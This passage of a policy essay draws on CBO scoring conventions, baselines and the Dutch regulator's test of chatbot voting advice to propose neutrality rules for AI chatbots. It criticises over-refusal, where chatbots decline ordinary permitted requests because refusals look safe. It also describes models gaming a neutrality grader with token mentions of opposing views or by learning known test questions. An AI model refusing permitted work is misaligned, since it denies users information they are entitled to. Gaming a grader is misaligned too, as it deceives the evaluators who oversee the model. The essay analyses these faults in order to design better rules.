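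CBO's explanation in 1990 was mostly about power. It suggested that GAO's size and its head's long term might protect GAO from political pressure. It thought that behaving like the Legislative Analyst would be unacceptable for CBO because the congressional budget process is so intensely political. On this view, an office can make recommendations if it is strong enough to withstand the political reaction.

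Whether to recommend also depends on the kind of question. GAO often examines existing programmes, whose goals Congress has already chosen. If its auditors find rich families collecting a benefit meant for poor ones, they can recommend better checks without deciding whether the benefit should exist. CBO, however, usually receives a bill while the parties are still fighting over its goal.

The Legislative Analyst also works on choices that legislators have yet to make. Its recommendations give them something concrete to act on, which CBO's estimates don't, but they also give the office a position to defend. If it advises against a programme and later publishes a high cost estimate for it, supporters can suspect that the office is justifying its own advice.

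It is hard to tell whether making recommendations has reduced trust in GAO. The White House's recent anger at the agency followed its findings that the administration had illegally withheld money, which are legal judgments rather than policy advice. CBO makes no recommendations, and Republicans have called it partisan anyway. So an office can be nonpartisan without a ban on recommendations, and the ban doesn't protect it from every accusation. The ban does prevent one kind of criticism, since a critic of the carbon tax estimate has to argue about emissions and prices rather than CBO's opinion of the tax. It also gives the director an easy answer to a committee chairman who wants an endorsement.

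Britain's OBR has a much tighter restriction. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to take account of the government's policies and forbids it from considering the effects of alternative policies. The OBR can therefore judge whether the Chancellor's plans meet the fiscal targets, but it can't work out whether the opposition's plans would do better. This keeps it out of election campaigns but leaves voters without an official comparison. The Dutch CPB provides one by analysing the programmes of parties that ask. A chatbot under the OBR's restriction would be little help to someone choosing between two policies.

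### A no-recommendation rule for a model

A developer could turn CBO's practice into a rule like this:

> When a user asks which side of a contested policy question is right, do not choose a side. Describe the main effects of each option, including the option of doing nothing. For each option, include the best-supported finding that its advocates would rather leave out. State established facts as facts, without attributing them to a side. Name the value judgment that remains.

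Ideally the model would give every finding that bears on the choice, but no answer of reasonable length could do that and no grader could confirm that it had, so the rule sets a minimum.

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should tax carbon. Using CBO's figures, the AI system could say that a $25 tax would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over ten years and reduce emissions by roughly a tenth. It would add that the tax would take a slightly larger share of income from poorer households and do little for the climate unless other countries acted too. It would also describe the growing risk of damage if nobody acts, and explain that the answer depends partly on how much weight the user gives to people in other countries and to later generations.

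Two graders of this answer would probably agree that the model hadn't chosen a side, had covered inaction and had named a value judgment. They might disagree about whether it had picked the best-supported unwelcome finding, so that part of the rule needs a grader who knows the subject, or one grader from each side.

The model can go further when the user chooses the goal, much as Congress does for GAO. If a user asks, "If I want to cut emissions at the lowest cost, is a tax better than regulation?", the model can answer that economists generally favour the tax, because this is a finding about how to meet the user's goal and not the model's own verdict on the policy.

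People often use "neutral" for several kinds of refusal, and the rule permits only one of them.

| What the model might decline to do | Example | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | "Should the US tax carbon?" | Decline to choose, and give the effects |
| Answer at all | "What would a carbon tax do?" | Answer |
| Write what a directed request asks for | "Write a speech against a carbon tax" | Write the speech |
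| State an established fact | "Do carbon emissions contribute to climate change?" | Say yes |

CBO's conduct supports these distinctions. It takes up subjects the parties are fighting over, since those are the ones on which Congress most needs estimates. In the carbon tax entry, CBO stated the basic climate science even though some members of Congress dispute it.

CBO's work for committees is a fair parallel to a directed request, although CBO doesn't write speeches. Its analysts give preliminary estimates that help a committee reshape a bill, whatever they think of the bill, and people don't take this help as an endorsement. Similarly, a speech that a user requests from a chatbot expresses the user's position. A model that writes the speech for one side but declines to write it for the other favors the first side, even if it never states an opinion.

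A model that refuses too much leaves users without the information they asked for, and its refusals can fall more heavily on one side. Later sections give the test evidence on this imbalance. Developers may be tempted to allow excessive refusals because a refusal contains no biased sentence that a critic could quote, so it looks safe when a grader reads it alone.

The word "contested" is the weakest part of the rule. CBO can draw the boundary easily because it makes no recommendations on any policy before Congress. A chatbot also gets questions about whether slavery was wrong, and treating that as an open question would be absurd. A developer could define a contested question as one on which the main parties in a country's legislature currently disagree. Outsiders could check whether a question meets this definition, and the answer would not depend on the developer's sympathies. But a major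 party could make an abhorrent policy "contested" by adopting it. The model would then withhold its verdict, though it would still have to describe the policy's effects on people plainly.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

The question "Whom should I vote for?" asks directly for a recommendation. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested the voting advice that chatbots give. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat for advice based on 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

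The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Those shares add up to 55%, probably because they were rounded down.

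The result is worse than it sounds because every party had the same number of profiles, so a tool that matched voters to parties accurately would have put each party first about equally often. The AP names eleven parties in its findings, and with at least that many in the test, any two should together have come first in no more than about 18% of cases. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

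Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that the chatbots had recommended one party to nearly everyone on the left and another to nearly everyone on the right. He suggested that a language model, which works by predicting likely text, picks the party that seems a safe choice for each side. This explains why the chatbots favored the two parties projected in polls to win the most seats, but not why they also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since that right-wing party is fairly new and gets less coverage.

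A test for left-wing or right-wing bias might have missed the problem, because the main beneficiaries were one party on each side, with fairly similar shares. The losers included the political centre and several small parties, so a model can serve many voters badly even if it treats left and right alike.

The AP compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that ask voters some 30 questions and compare their answers with the parties' positions. It says these sites don't give voting advice, because they only show where the parties stand and which ones fit the user's preferences. That distinction seems weak, since showing a voter one party at the top of a list is close to advising a vote for it. The sites' real advantage is that outsiders can check how they matched answers to parties. Van der Burgt said that neither his agency nor the public could find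 out why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

The profiles in this test supplied the values, so the chatbots only had to find the party that fitted them, and they failed. The conditional answers described above therefore need a limit. When a user supplies the values and asks for the best match, the model shouldn't name a party unless it can set out each party's position on each issue the user raised, with its source, so that the user can find any mistakes.

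Van der Burgt would prefer chatbots to refuse all requests for voting advice, as they refuse to help people make improvised weapons. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, would prefer that people ask chatbots about the parties but not for a recommendation. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. A model that refused every question about the election would deny these benefits to the people who seem to gain most.

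A German project shows that a chatbot can discuss an election without recommending a party. Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat before the February 2025 federal election. It draws on party manifestos, attributes claims to the parties rather than stating them as fact, and tells users when a party hasn't addressed their question. Schimpf thinks it is less biased than an ordinary chatbot, but concedes that a determined user can still push it in a biased direction.

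Developers have replaced the models that the AP tested, so its percentages don't describe today's chatbots. But the problem continued after the Dutch election. *Researchers* (2026), published by the University of Copenhagen in April, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for. Like the AP, the Danish researchers advised against using chatbots for this purpose.

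### Whether withholding a verdict favours one side

Refusing to make recommendations may help whoever wants things to stay as they are. A bill fails unless enough legislators support it, so an adviser who never recommends passing one could make inaction more likely.

CBO reduces this problem by describing what would happen if lawmakers did nothing. It opens the 2024 options volume with a projection that, under current law, federal debt will grow to 122% of GDP in 2034 and 166% in 2054. It warns that such debt could slow economic growth and raise the risk of a fiscal crisis, and says that lawmakers would need to make significant changes to put the budget on a sustainable path. This is a strong statement, but it is conditional on the goal of sustainability, and CBO doesn't tell lawmakers whether to raise taxes or cut benefits. For the same reason, the model's rule includes the option of doing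 nothing.

Some bias towards the status quo may remain, because some people act only when an adviser pushes them. But a model that pushed people would push millions of them in the same direction, chosen by its developer. That seems a worse risk than leaving some of them undecided.

A more serious difficulty is that an adviser can steer people by choosing which effects to report, without stating a conclusion. Every option in the 2024 volume reduces the deficit, so the collection directs attention to that goal even though CBO endorses none of them.

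The carbon tax entries show how much the selection of effects can vary. In the 2013 version, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) said that cutting carbon emissions would also reduce other pollutants, and it cited a study that valued the resulting health benefits at $10 to $20 per ton under a $29 tax. The 2018 version omits this point. It also lacks any discussion of how the tax would affect rich and poor households, which the 2022 version covers at length. Nothing suggests that CBO was trying to help either side, but a legislator who relied on the 2018 entry would not have learned about the health benefits, which support the tax, or the burden on poorer households, which counts against it.

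An omission is easier to defend when it follows from a standing rule. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Congressional Budget Office Looks at a Carbon Tax* that CBO had not analysed one likely use of the revenue, wasteful projects for politically connected companies. CBO takes proposals as written, which rules out such guesses. The same practice keeps the agency from assuming that a later Congress would spend the money wisely, so it doesn't favour the tax's supporters.

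A developer can constrain the choice of effects by fixing a list for each type of policy. For taxes, the list might include revenue, the burden on different income groups, the effect on the economy, and progress towards the tax's stated purpose. The model would cover the same items for a tax cut as for a tax rise. People from opposing sides could propose additions before the developer adopts the list, which would make it less likely to omit one side's concerns.

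No list will fit every case. CBO noted in 2013, for instance, that a carbon tax could worsen the shortage of nuclear waste storage if it led to more nuclear power, and few people would think to put that on a general list for taxes. A chatbot has an advantage over a printed volume because users can ask about anything the answer left out. But they can only ask about effects they have thought of, so the model should also name any important effect it has not covered.

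## Writing the rules before the case arrives: scoring conventions

Scorekeepers in Washington follow scoring conventions, which are standing rules about what an estimate counts and how. They do this to avoid the suspicion that they worked backwards from a total they wanted. The best known conventions are the 16 scorekeeping guidelines shared by the House and Senate Budget Committees, CBO, and the President's budget office, OMB.

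In 1990 Congress gave OMB much of the power to estimate what new laws cost, because a Supreme Court ruling had narrowed Congress's choices. The legislators who negotiated the 1990 law complained that OMB had not always been objective, so they set out guidelines for OMB and Congress's own scorekeepers to follow.

### The scorekeeping guidelines

OMB's *Appendix A—Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025) gives the current text, which is based on a 1997 version. The scorekeepers review the guidelines periodically but can change one only if all four agree. That seldom happens, according to Budget Counsel, a website on budget law, although they made some changes in 2015 and 2016. Because the decision must be unanimous, a party that controls the House, the Senate or the White House can veto a change. When one party controls all three, only CBO can block a change that party wants.

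In *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting* (2024), CBO's general counsel, Mark Hadley, writes that the guidelines are meant to help scorekeepers attribute each budgetary effect to the bill that causes it and to keep the treatment of bills consistent over time and across programmes. Many of the guidelines are too technical to interest anyone outside the budget offices, but a few deal with tricks that any reader can recognise.

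Guideline 3 stops one committee from spending at another's expense. If the Appropriations Committee puts a more generous benefit rule into its annual spending bill, the scorekeepers charge the cost to the committee's own allowance.

Guideline 10 covers spending that depends on a later event. If a bill pays farmers only after a drought, the scorekeepers estimate the spending from the best available information about whether and when a drought will come. If the money can't be spent until Congress passes a further appropriation, they count it under the later bill.

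Guideline 15 covers sales of public property. Suppose the government could sell a dam for $1 billion, but keeping it would earn $1.3 billion in today's money after upkeep. The sale would lose $300 million, so the scorekeepers wouldn't count the $1 billion as deficit reduction. Otherwise Congress could sell property at a loss every year and report the proceeds as savings. The guideline also sets the interest rate for converting future income into today's money at two percentage points above the rate on comparable Treasury securities, so an analyst who favours a sale can't choose a higher rate to make the lost income look smaller.

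### Tax enforcement: a rule that departs from the best estimate

Guideline 14 is harder to defend. When a bill funds a programme's administration rather than its benefits, the scorekeepers must ignore any extra revenue or savings that result. The rule matters most for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, because its auditors usually collect more than they cost.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a climate, health and tax law that Democrats passed through reconciliation, gave the IRS $79.6 billion to spend by 2031. CBO expected the money to bring in $180.4 billion in extra revenue, but under scorekeeping guideline 14 it left that revenue out of the official score and reported it separately. A year later, CBO scored a Senate amendment that would have taken back $25 billion of the enforcement money.

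| | IRS spending | Revenue | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 increase, official score | up $79.6 billion | not counted | up $79.6 billion |
| 2022 increase, CBO's own estimate | up $79.6 billion | up $180.4 billion | down $100.8 billion |
| 2023 proposed cut, official score | down $25.0 billion | down $48.8 billion | up $23.8 billion |

The figures for 2022 cover the decade to 2031, and those for the proposed cut run to 2033. In *CBO Scores IRA with $238 Billion of Deficit Reduction*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) put the whole 2022 law's deficit reduction at $238 billion, including the IRS revenue. Without that revenue, the reduction is about $58 billion.

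The size of the missing revenue is uncertain. The 2024 version of CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues* explains how the agency estimates it. CBO starts from a benchmark return of $6.40 for each extra dollar spent on enforcement. It lowers that return as spending grows, because the IRS pursues the most profitable cases first and good auditors become harder to find. It lowers the return further each year as taxpayers learn to avoid the new checks. It then adds an amount for people who voluntarily pay more after an audit.

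Small decisions can change an estimate by billions of dollars. CBO's *Additional Information About Increased Enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service* (2022) gives two reasons why CBO lowered its earlier figure of $203.7 billion for the 2022 law. Congress had removed provisions that would have let the IRS hire faster and pay some staff more, and the Treasury Secretary had told the agency not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households earning less than $400,000.

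Phillip Swagel (2023) told Congress in *Additional Information on the Estimate of Rescinding Funding for Tax Enforcement* that scorekeepers adopted guideline 14 partly to stop legislators from using possible but uncertain receipts to pay for spending in the same bill. Without the rule, a committee short of money could add auditors to its bill and count the taxes they might collect. The amount it could count would depend on whose forecast Congress used. For a similar $80 billion IRS funding plan in 2021, OMB projected $320 billion of revenue and CBO about $200 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates $120 Billion from IRS Funding Boost*. If Congress had counted the revenue using the forecast from OMB, the White House's own budget office, the White House would have had, on paper, about $120 billion more to spend.

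Later events partly supported this caution. The IRS hired fewer specialist auditors in 2023 than planned, which lowered CBO's projection of enforcement revenue, although new research on audited taxpayers pushed it up. Congress also took back $1.4 billion of the money within a year. If the 2022 law had spent all the expected revenue in advance, part of its funding would already have been in doubt.

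The rule has an obvious flaw, which Swagel acknowledged in the same letter. Scorekeepers count the revenue that a cut to IRS funding would lose but ignore the revenue that new funding would bring in. *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?* (Arnon and Smetters, 2023) points out that almost any change to the agency's budget therefore appears to increase the deficit. If one Congress cut the funding and the next restored it, the official scores would show the deficit rising twice, even though the IRS would end up roughly where it began.

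This asymmetry creates a bias towards leaving IRS funding alone, but the bias isn't obviously partisan. Democrats have generally wanted to expand the agency and get no credit for the added revenue, while Republicans have wanted to shrink it and have the lost revenue counted against them, so neither party can use the IRS budget to finance its other plans. In autumn 2023, for example, House Republicans proposed to pay for aid to Israel by taking $14.3 billion from the IRS, and CBO estimated that the cut would add $12.5 billion to deficits.

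Legislators can trust a rule like this because its error is public and predictable. They know which effect the score omits, and CBO tells them how large it thinks that effect is, so they can correct the official figure themselves. They couldn't do that for an analyst's unstated hunch that one bill's promised savings were more believable than another's. CBO also includes the revenue in its baseline once the bill becomes law, so the omission affects the bill's score but not later forecasts.

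Publishing a second figure lets each side choose the one it prefers. During the 2022 debate, CBO's official score of an earlier version of the bill showed about $102 billion of deficit reduction. The sponsors claimed about $300 billion, which Accounting Today reported was in line with CBO's analysis once the IRS revenue was included. This drawback seems acceptable, because both numbers came from the same agency and anyone could find the reason for the difference.

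Changing guideline 14 requires all four scorekeepers to agree, so the rule would survive even if three of them disliked it. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it seems.

### Conventional and dynamic estimates

The biggest dispute over conventions is about economic growth. A conventional estimate, the kind CBO normally produces, holds the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic estimate also includes the bill's effects on the whole economy and the resulting effects on the budget.

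The Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2023) illustrates the difference with a rise in the corporate tax rate. Companies would borrow more, because the tax system favors debt over shares, and a conventional estimate includes the revenue lost that way. Companies might also invest less, which would reduce production and taxable income, but only a dynamic estimate includes that loss.

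Supporters of dynamic estimates argue that leaving out effects on economic growth biases Congress against policies meant to encourage work and investment. Opponents reply that nobody can predict these effects reliably, and that assuming the same total output for every bill at least treats all bills alike. Both sides appeal to accuracy and consistency, so a general commitment to either value won't settle the dispute.

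The estimators have sometimes departed from their convention. When they scored large immigration bills, they included the effect of a bigger workforce even in conventional estimates, because adding workers was a central effect of the bills and leaving it out would have badly distorted the result. The exception seems sensible, but it shows that someone still has to decide when a convention no longer fits.

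A Republican House majority required dynamic estimates for major bills from 2015 to 2018. Democrats removed the requirement when they took over in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to House Rules Affecting the Congressional Budget Process (118th Congress)*. Each new House adopts its own rules when it convenes, so the requirement is never secure for more than two years. The scorekeeping guidelines have been far more stable, probably in part because a House majority can rewrite the chamber's rules alone but needs the agreement of the Senate committee, CBO and OMB to change guideline 14.

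CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation applied the restored rule to the Republican tax and spending bill of 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA). CBO's conventional estimate for the version the House passed was $2.4 trillion over ten years. Two weeks later, CBO and the Joint Committee published the dynamic estimate, which was $2.8 trillion over the same period.

CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* breaks down the difference:

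- Faster growth would bring in $124 billion of extra revenue.
- Spending other than interest would rise by $39 billion.
- Higher interest rates would add $441 billion to the cost of debt the government was already expected to have.

The net effect is $356 billion in additional deficits. Including interest on the bill's own borrowing raises the two totals to $3.0 trillion and $3.4 trillion.

Democrats had removed the dynamic scoring rule and Republicans had restored it because both expected growth to make tax cuts look cheaper. Instead, the rule made this bill look more expensive. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) argued for the President that the legislation would bring prosperity and lower deficits. But his allies could hardly accuse CBO of choosing the dynamic method to embarrass them, because a Republican House had chosen it two years earlier. Setting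 a rule in advance is most useful in cases like this one, where the rule's own sponsors dislike the result.

Evidence also supports the opponents' worry about uncertainty. CRFB compared several outside models of the House bill. The Tax Foundation, which looked only at the tax provisions and left out the effects of higher debt, estimated that growth would recover $895 billion. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that economic effects would add $861 billion to the cost. Economic effects made the bill more expensive in every model that included higher interest rates, so much of the disagreement comes from what the modellers chose to count.

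Congress has so far used conventional estimates to enforce its budget rules and dynamic estimates for information. IRS revenue is treated similarly, with a stable figure used for enforcement and a more complete but less certain one shown beside it.

### How people game fixed rules

People who know how an official will measure their proposal can design it to suit the measure. This is easy to do under Guideline 11, which covers leases. If an agency's contract counts as an operating lease and has a cancellation clause, the scorekeepers may charge only the first year's rent and the cost of cancelling. To count as an operating lease, the contract must, among other conditions, last no more than 75% of the property's useful life. For a building that will last 40 years, the limit is 30 years, so an agency that would otherwise want a slightly longer lease has good reason to ask for 30. The scorekeepers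 have added conditions that are harder to adjust, such as the existence of a private market for the same kind of property.

The usual way to lower a tax bill's score is to add an expiry date. A tax cut that ends after four years costs less over a ten-year window than a permanent one, even if its sponsors intend to renew it. The 2025 House bill ended its tax breaks for tips, overtime, older people and car loans in 2028. Their costs, listed in the American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), add up to about $288 billion. If Congress made all the bill's temporary provisions permanent, its total cost with interest would rise from $3.0 trillion to $5.0 trillion, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates $3 Trillion of Debt from House-Passed OBBBA*.

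Democrats had used the same method in 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act extended larger health insurance subsidies for only three years, at a cost of $64 billion. CRFB estimated that a permanent extension would have shrunk the law's deficit reduction from $238 billion to about $90 billion.

The official scores were correct for these bills as written. Some temporary provisions do end, and scorekeepers who guessed which ones Congress would renew would be making political predictions. Part of the difficulty comes from the current-law baseline, which generally assumes that laws expire on schedule. CBO usually handles this by keeping the convention and answering an additional question. For example, when a Republican congressman asked about the Democrats' Build Back Better bill, CBO reported what some of its temporary policies would cost if they were permanent.

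The Dutch have a version of this problem at election time, when the CPB calculates the effects of party programmes, as it has since the 1980s. Parties submit their measures in confidence, see preliminary results, and can adjust their plans before publication. The process forces them to turn slogans into specific taxes and spending, which helps voters. But Dutch critics have long complained that parties design their programmes to score well in the model. Such a party would choose a tax credit that raises employment in the CPB's calculations over a teaching reform whose benefits the model can't capture well, and it would trim each measure until the summary figures looked respectable.

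Developers of language models have the same opportunity on a larger scale. Suppose a grader gives credit whenever an answer mentions an opposing view. A model trained against that grader may end every answer by saying that critics disagree, even when their objection is weak. If the developer also knows the test questions, the model can learn good answers to those and pass the test while remaining slanted on others, much as a bill can fit the budget window and still be expensive.

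A tester can hide the questions but should publish the rules, so that the public can judge whether they are fair. Congress gets something similar by accident, since nobody in 1997 knew which bills the guidelines would apply to. A tester has to arrange it by writing new questions and withholding them until after the test. Publishing the questions once they are out of use would let outsiders check that they were fair.

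### Forum AI's rules for different kinds of request

The closest AI equivalent to scoring conventions comes from Forum AI, which sells evaluations of AI systems. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns the judgment of experts in politics, journalism and intelligence into written standards, then builds an automated grader to apply them.

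Senior experts reviewed real answers from AI models and explained what they liked or disliked. They settled on a flowchart that begins with the type of request and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is approximately neutral. The request comes first because whether an answer is neutral depends on what was asked. A one-sided essay, for example, is a good response to someone who asked for one but not to someone who asked for an overview.

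The main types are below, with examples added for illustration.

| Type of request | Example | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "How much revenue would this tax raise?" | No pretence that weak evidence equals strong evidence |
| Directed | "Write a speech against the tax" | The model writes the speech; refusing is a failure |
| Loaded | "Why do greedy politicians want this tax?" | The model corrects the premise without swinging to the other side |
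| Normative | "Should we have this tax?" | Balance, without steering the user |
| Open-ended | "What should I know about this tax?" | Real complexity where the answer claims there is some |

Under the rule for open-ended requests, Forum AI's graders fail an answer that calls an issue complicated unless its content reflects that complexity. A crude test would miss the fault in an answer that calls an issue complicated and then gives only one side's case.

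Each rule has a name, examples of answers that pass and fail, and a substitution or removal test. Forum AI has not published the tests, so we can only infer how they work from their names. In a substitution test, a grader might swap the parties in a sentence such as "Republicans claim the tax hurts growth, while Democrats note that it cuts pollution". If the sentence now seems unfair to the other party, the original verbs favored one party. In a removal test, the grader might delete a phrase and check whether the answer has lost any information or only a hint of disapproval. When a grader feels that an answer is slanted, another person can repeat these tests to check.

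Goldfarb and colleagues checked whether experts could apply the standards consistently. Two experts, working separately, judged about 160 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random guessing would produce. If half the answers deserved to pass, two people guessing at random would disagree about half the time. An alpha of 0.72 would then mean that the actual graders disagreed 28% as often as that, or on about one answer in seven.

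Forum AI had set 0.67 as the minimum level of agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.80 for firm conclusions and accepted 0.67 only for tentative ones. With a sample this small, the plausible range is 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the company's minimum. Agreement on whether a failed answer leaned left or right was 0.65, just below that minimum.

The researchers then compared the automated grader with the experts' final verdicts, after a senior expert had settled the disagreements. They report an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the answers the grader put in a category that truly belonged there, according to the experts. Recall is the share of the answers belonging in the category that the grader found. The formula is

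F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A grader that failed every answer would catch all the biased ones, but its poor precision would lower its F1 score. Forum AI's figure averages the scores for passing and failing answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Precision and recall were also both 0.86, so the grader matched the experts' final verdict on roughly 137 of 159 answers. It differed from that verdict on about 22, which is about as often as the two experts disagreed with each other.

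These results suggest that people can write neutrality rules precise enough for others to apply. A companion paper, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Fact-checkers judged whether individual claims in AI answers were true, and their agreement was only 0.39. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. They could differ, for instance, over how many governments have to criticise the UN Security Council before "most states" is accurate. Agreement on how to classify sources rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined its instructions. A seemingly objective subject can produce more disagreement than a political one if the instructions don't specify a threshold.

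But agreement between experts doesn't prove that the rules are fair. Forum AI chose the experts, and people with similar professional backgrounds may share a blind spot. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that another equally qualified panel might reach different verdicts. They also argue that AI companies need independent evaluators because they can't credibly evaluate themselves. The argument is reasonable, but it is also a reason to buy Forum AI's product, and every author works for the company.

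The choice of grader raises a similar concern. According to Wilde and colleagues, the neutrality grader runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it graded Claude Opus 4.7 among other models. The grader's close match with human experts reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove it.

Forum AI also doesn't publish its full flowcharts, which is hard to justify. It can easily justify withholding its test questions, because developers could otherwise train for them, and it aims to keep about 65% of the questions the same between rounds to measure progress. Anyone who doubts a CBO score can read guideline 14 and see why the revenue is missing. But when a model fails Forum AI's test, its developer and the public have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

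### Three conventions for a model

A developer could start with rules narrower than Forum AI's and publish them in full. One would cover the verbs that Forum AI's experts worried about:

> Describe comparable claims from opposing sides in comparable terms. Do not write that one side "claims" something and the other "points out" something unless the evidence for the two differs. If it does, state the difference.

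A developer can write this rule before any question arrives, and a grader can test it by swapping the parties. Readers can check whether a single answer follows it by looking at the verbs. They may still disagree about whether the evidence differs, but the rule requires the model to explain the difference, which gives them a specific claim to dispute.

Another convention would borrow CBO's treatment of tax enforcement:

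> When stating the cost of a bill or law, give the official score first. If the same body has published another estimate that counts more or fewer effects, give that too and explain the difference.

For the 2022 IRS funding, the model's answer would include both the official score, which omits the extra tax revenue and shows the funding adding $79.6 billion to deficits, and CBO's expectation that the funding would reduce them by $100.8 billion. For the 2025 House bill, it would include both the $2.4 trillion and $2.8 trillion estimates. The rule would have embarrassed Democrats in one case and Republicans in the other, and anyone can check the answers against the published estimates. Its weakness is that it depends on the scorekeeper. Many countries have no equivalent of CBO, and if a party captured the office that produces the score, the model would repeat that office's bias while appearing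 neutral.

The remaining convention concerns directed requests:

> When a user asks for the case for a position, make the strongest case that accurate facts allow. Do not add a rebuttal unless the user asks for one.

This rule can also be written before the request arrives, and it applies equally to speeches for and against a carbon tax. A reader can spot an unwanted rebuttal in a single answer, but an evaluator needs paired prompts to find out whether the model argues equally well for both sides. The words "accurate facts" also leave room for dispute, since a user may ask for the case for something false. The model could still present believers' arguments, as long as it attributed them and didn't vouch for them.

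None of these texts specifies who can change the rules. At present the developer can do so alone, at any time, just as the House can change its rule on dynamic estimates. Copying the unanimity requirement would give reviewers from opposing political sides a veto. That would stop a company from adjusting a rule to please a new government, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct, as the lopsided treatment of IRS funding shows. A company that revises its models every few months probably couldn't work that way. It could instead require a majority of the reviewers on each side to approve a change, and announce the new wording before any model uses it.

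## Choosing the point of comparison when the two sides dispute it

Scoring conventions determine what an estimate counts, but estimators also need something to compare the bill with, and that choice can change whether the bill appears to raise or lower deficits. In June 2025 Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO about the finance title of the Republican tax and spending bill, which contained the tax cuts along with large spending cuts. CBO's reply, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), estimated that the title would increase deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion from 2025 to 2034. A footnote reports that, against a different point of comparison, the same title would decrease deficits by $0.3 trillion over the same years.

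A bill's estimated cost depends on the baseline it is measured against. A current-law baseline assumes that laws take effect and expire as written. A current-policy baseline assumes that policies now in force continue even where the law says they expire. Suppose a tax credit costs $10 billion a year and the law ends it this December. A bill that renews it for a decade is scored at $100 billion against a current-law baseline and at zero against a current-policy baseline. Taxpayers receive the same credit either way, and the government borrows the same amount to pay for it.

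### What the law tells CBO to assume

CBO does not choose freely between the two. Section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires it to assume that tax and spending laws operate "in the manner specified in those laws", as the U.S. Code puts it. That is a current-law baseline, but the section then makes large exceptions:

- Most spending programmes that cost more than $50 million a year continue after their expiry dates.
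- Benefits such as Social Security pensions go out in full, even after the trust fund that pays them runs dry.
- Expiring excise taxes that feed a trust fund, such as those on petrol and air travel, continue at current rates.
- Programmes that Congress funds year by year keep their latest funding, adjusted for inflation.

Income tax cuts have no such exception. Most of the individual provisions of Trump's 2017 tax law were due to expire at the end of 2025, so they expired in CBO's projections too. CBO (2024) warned that other forecasters would probably allow for some chance of an extension, which would make their projections hard to compare with its own.

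Ben Cline, a Republican congressman, asked CBO to list and price every departure from current law. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gives the amounts in the January 2025 baseline for 2026 to 2035. Continuing the expiring programmes adds $1.8 trillion to projected spending, including $1.1 trillion for SNAP, the food aid programme. Paying benefits and transport commitments in full adds $1.7 trillion, mostly for Social Security. Continuing the excise taxes brings in $0.4 trillion. Together these assumptions add $3.1 trillion to projected deficits before interest. That total excludes the annually funded programmes, which account for far more.

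CBO's baseline also reflects regulations that an administration has formally proposed but not finalized. CBO typically includes 50% of a proposed rule's estimated effect and adds the other half when the rule becomes final. The baseline called "current law" is therefore a mixture of law, statutory exceptions and agreed compromises.

A supporter of the 2017 tax cuts can fairly complain about this mixture. Congress can renew SNAP on the same terms at no cost in the official score, because the baseline assumes the programme will continue past its expiry date, but extending an expiring income tax cut on the same terms counts as new borrowing. Since one party tends to prefer spending programmes and the other tax cuts, the rule appears to help the first.

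The reply is that scorekeepers should count each cost once. In 1997 Congress limited the automatic exception to programmes that already existed. For newer ones, the legislators who negotiated the change wrote that the baseline should be consistent with how scorekeepers had originally treated the programme, according to the text reproduced by Budget Counsel (2018). If the original score charged for a permanent programme, a renewal is scored as free because Congress has already accepted the cost. By contrast, House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025) points out that Republicans deliberately made the 2017 tax cuts temporary, because permanent ones would have broken the Byrd rule against raising deficits after the budget window. The original score therefore left out the cost of the later years, and if the baseline then assumed an extension, no score would ever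 include it.

This reply works well for the tax cuts and newer programmes but badly for older programmes such as SNAP, which continue in the baseline regardless of how they were first scored. The complaint does have some force against section 257. But it is an argument for amending the section for both taxes and spending before the next bill arrives, and it gives little support to changing how one set of tax cuts is treated while Congress is voting on them.

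### Alternatives beside the baseline

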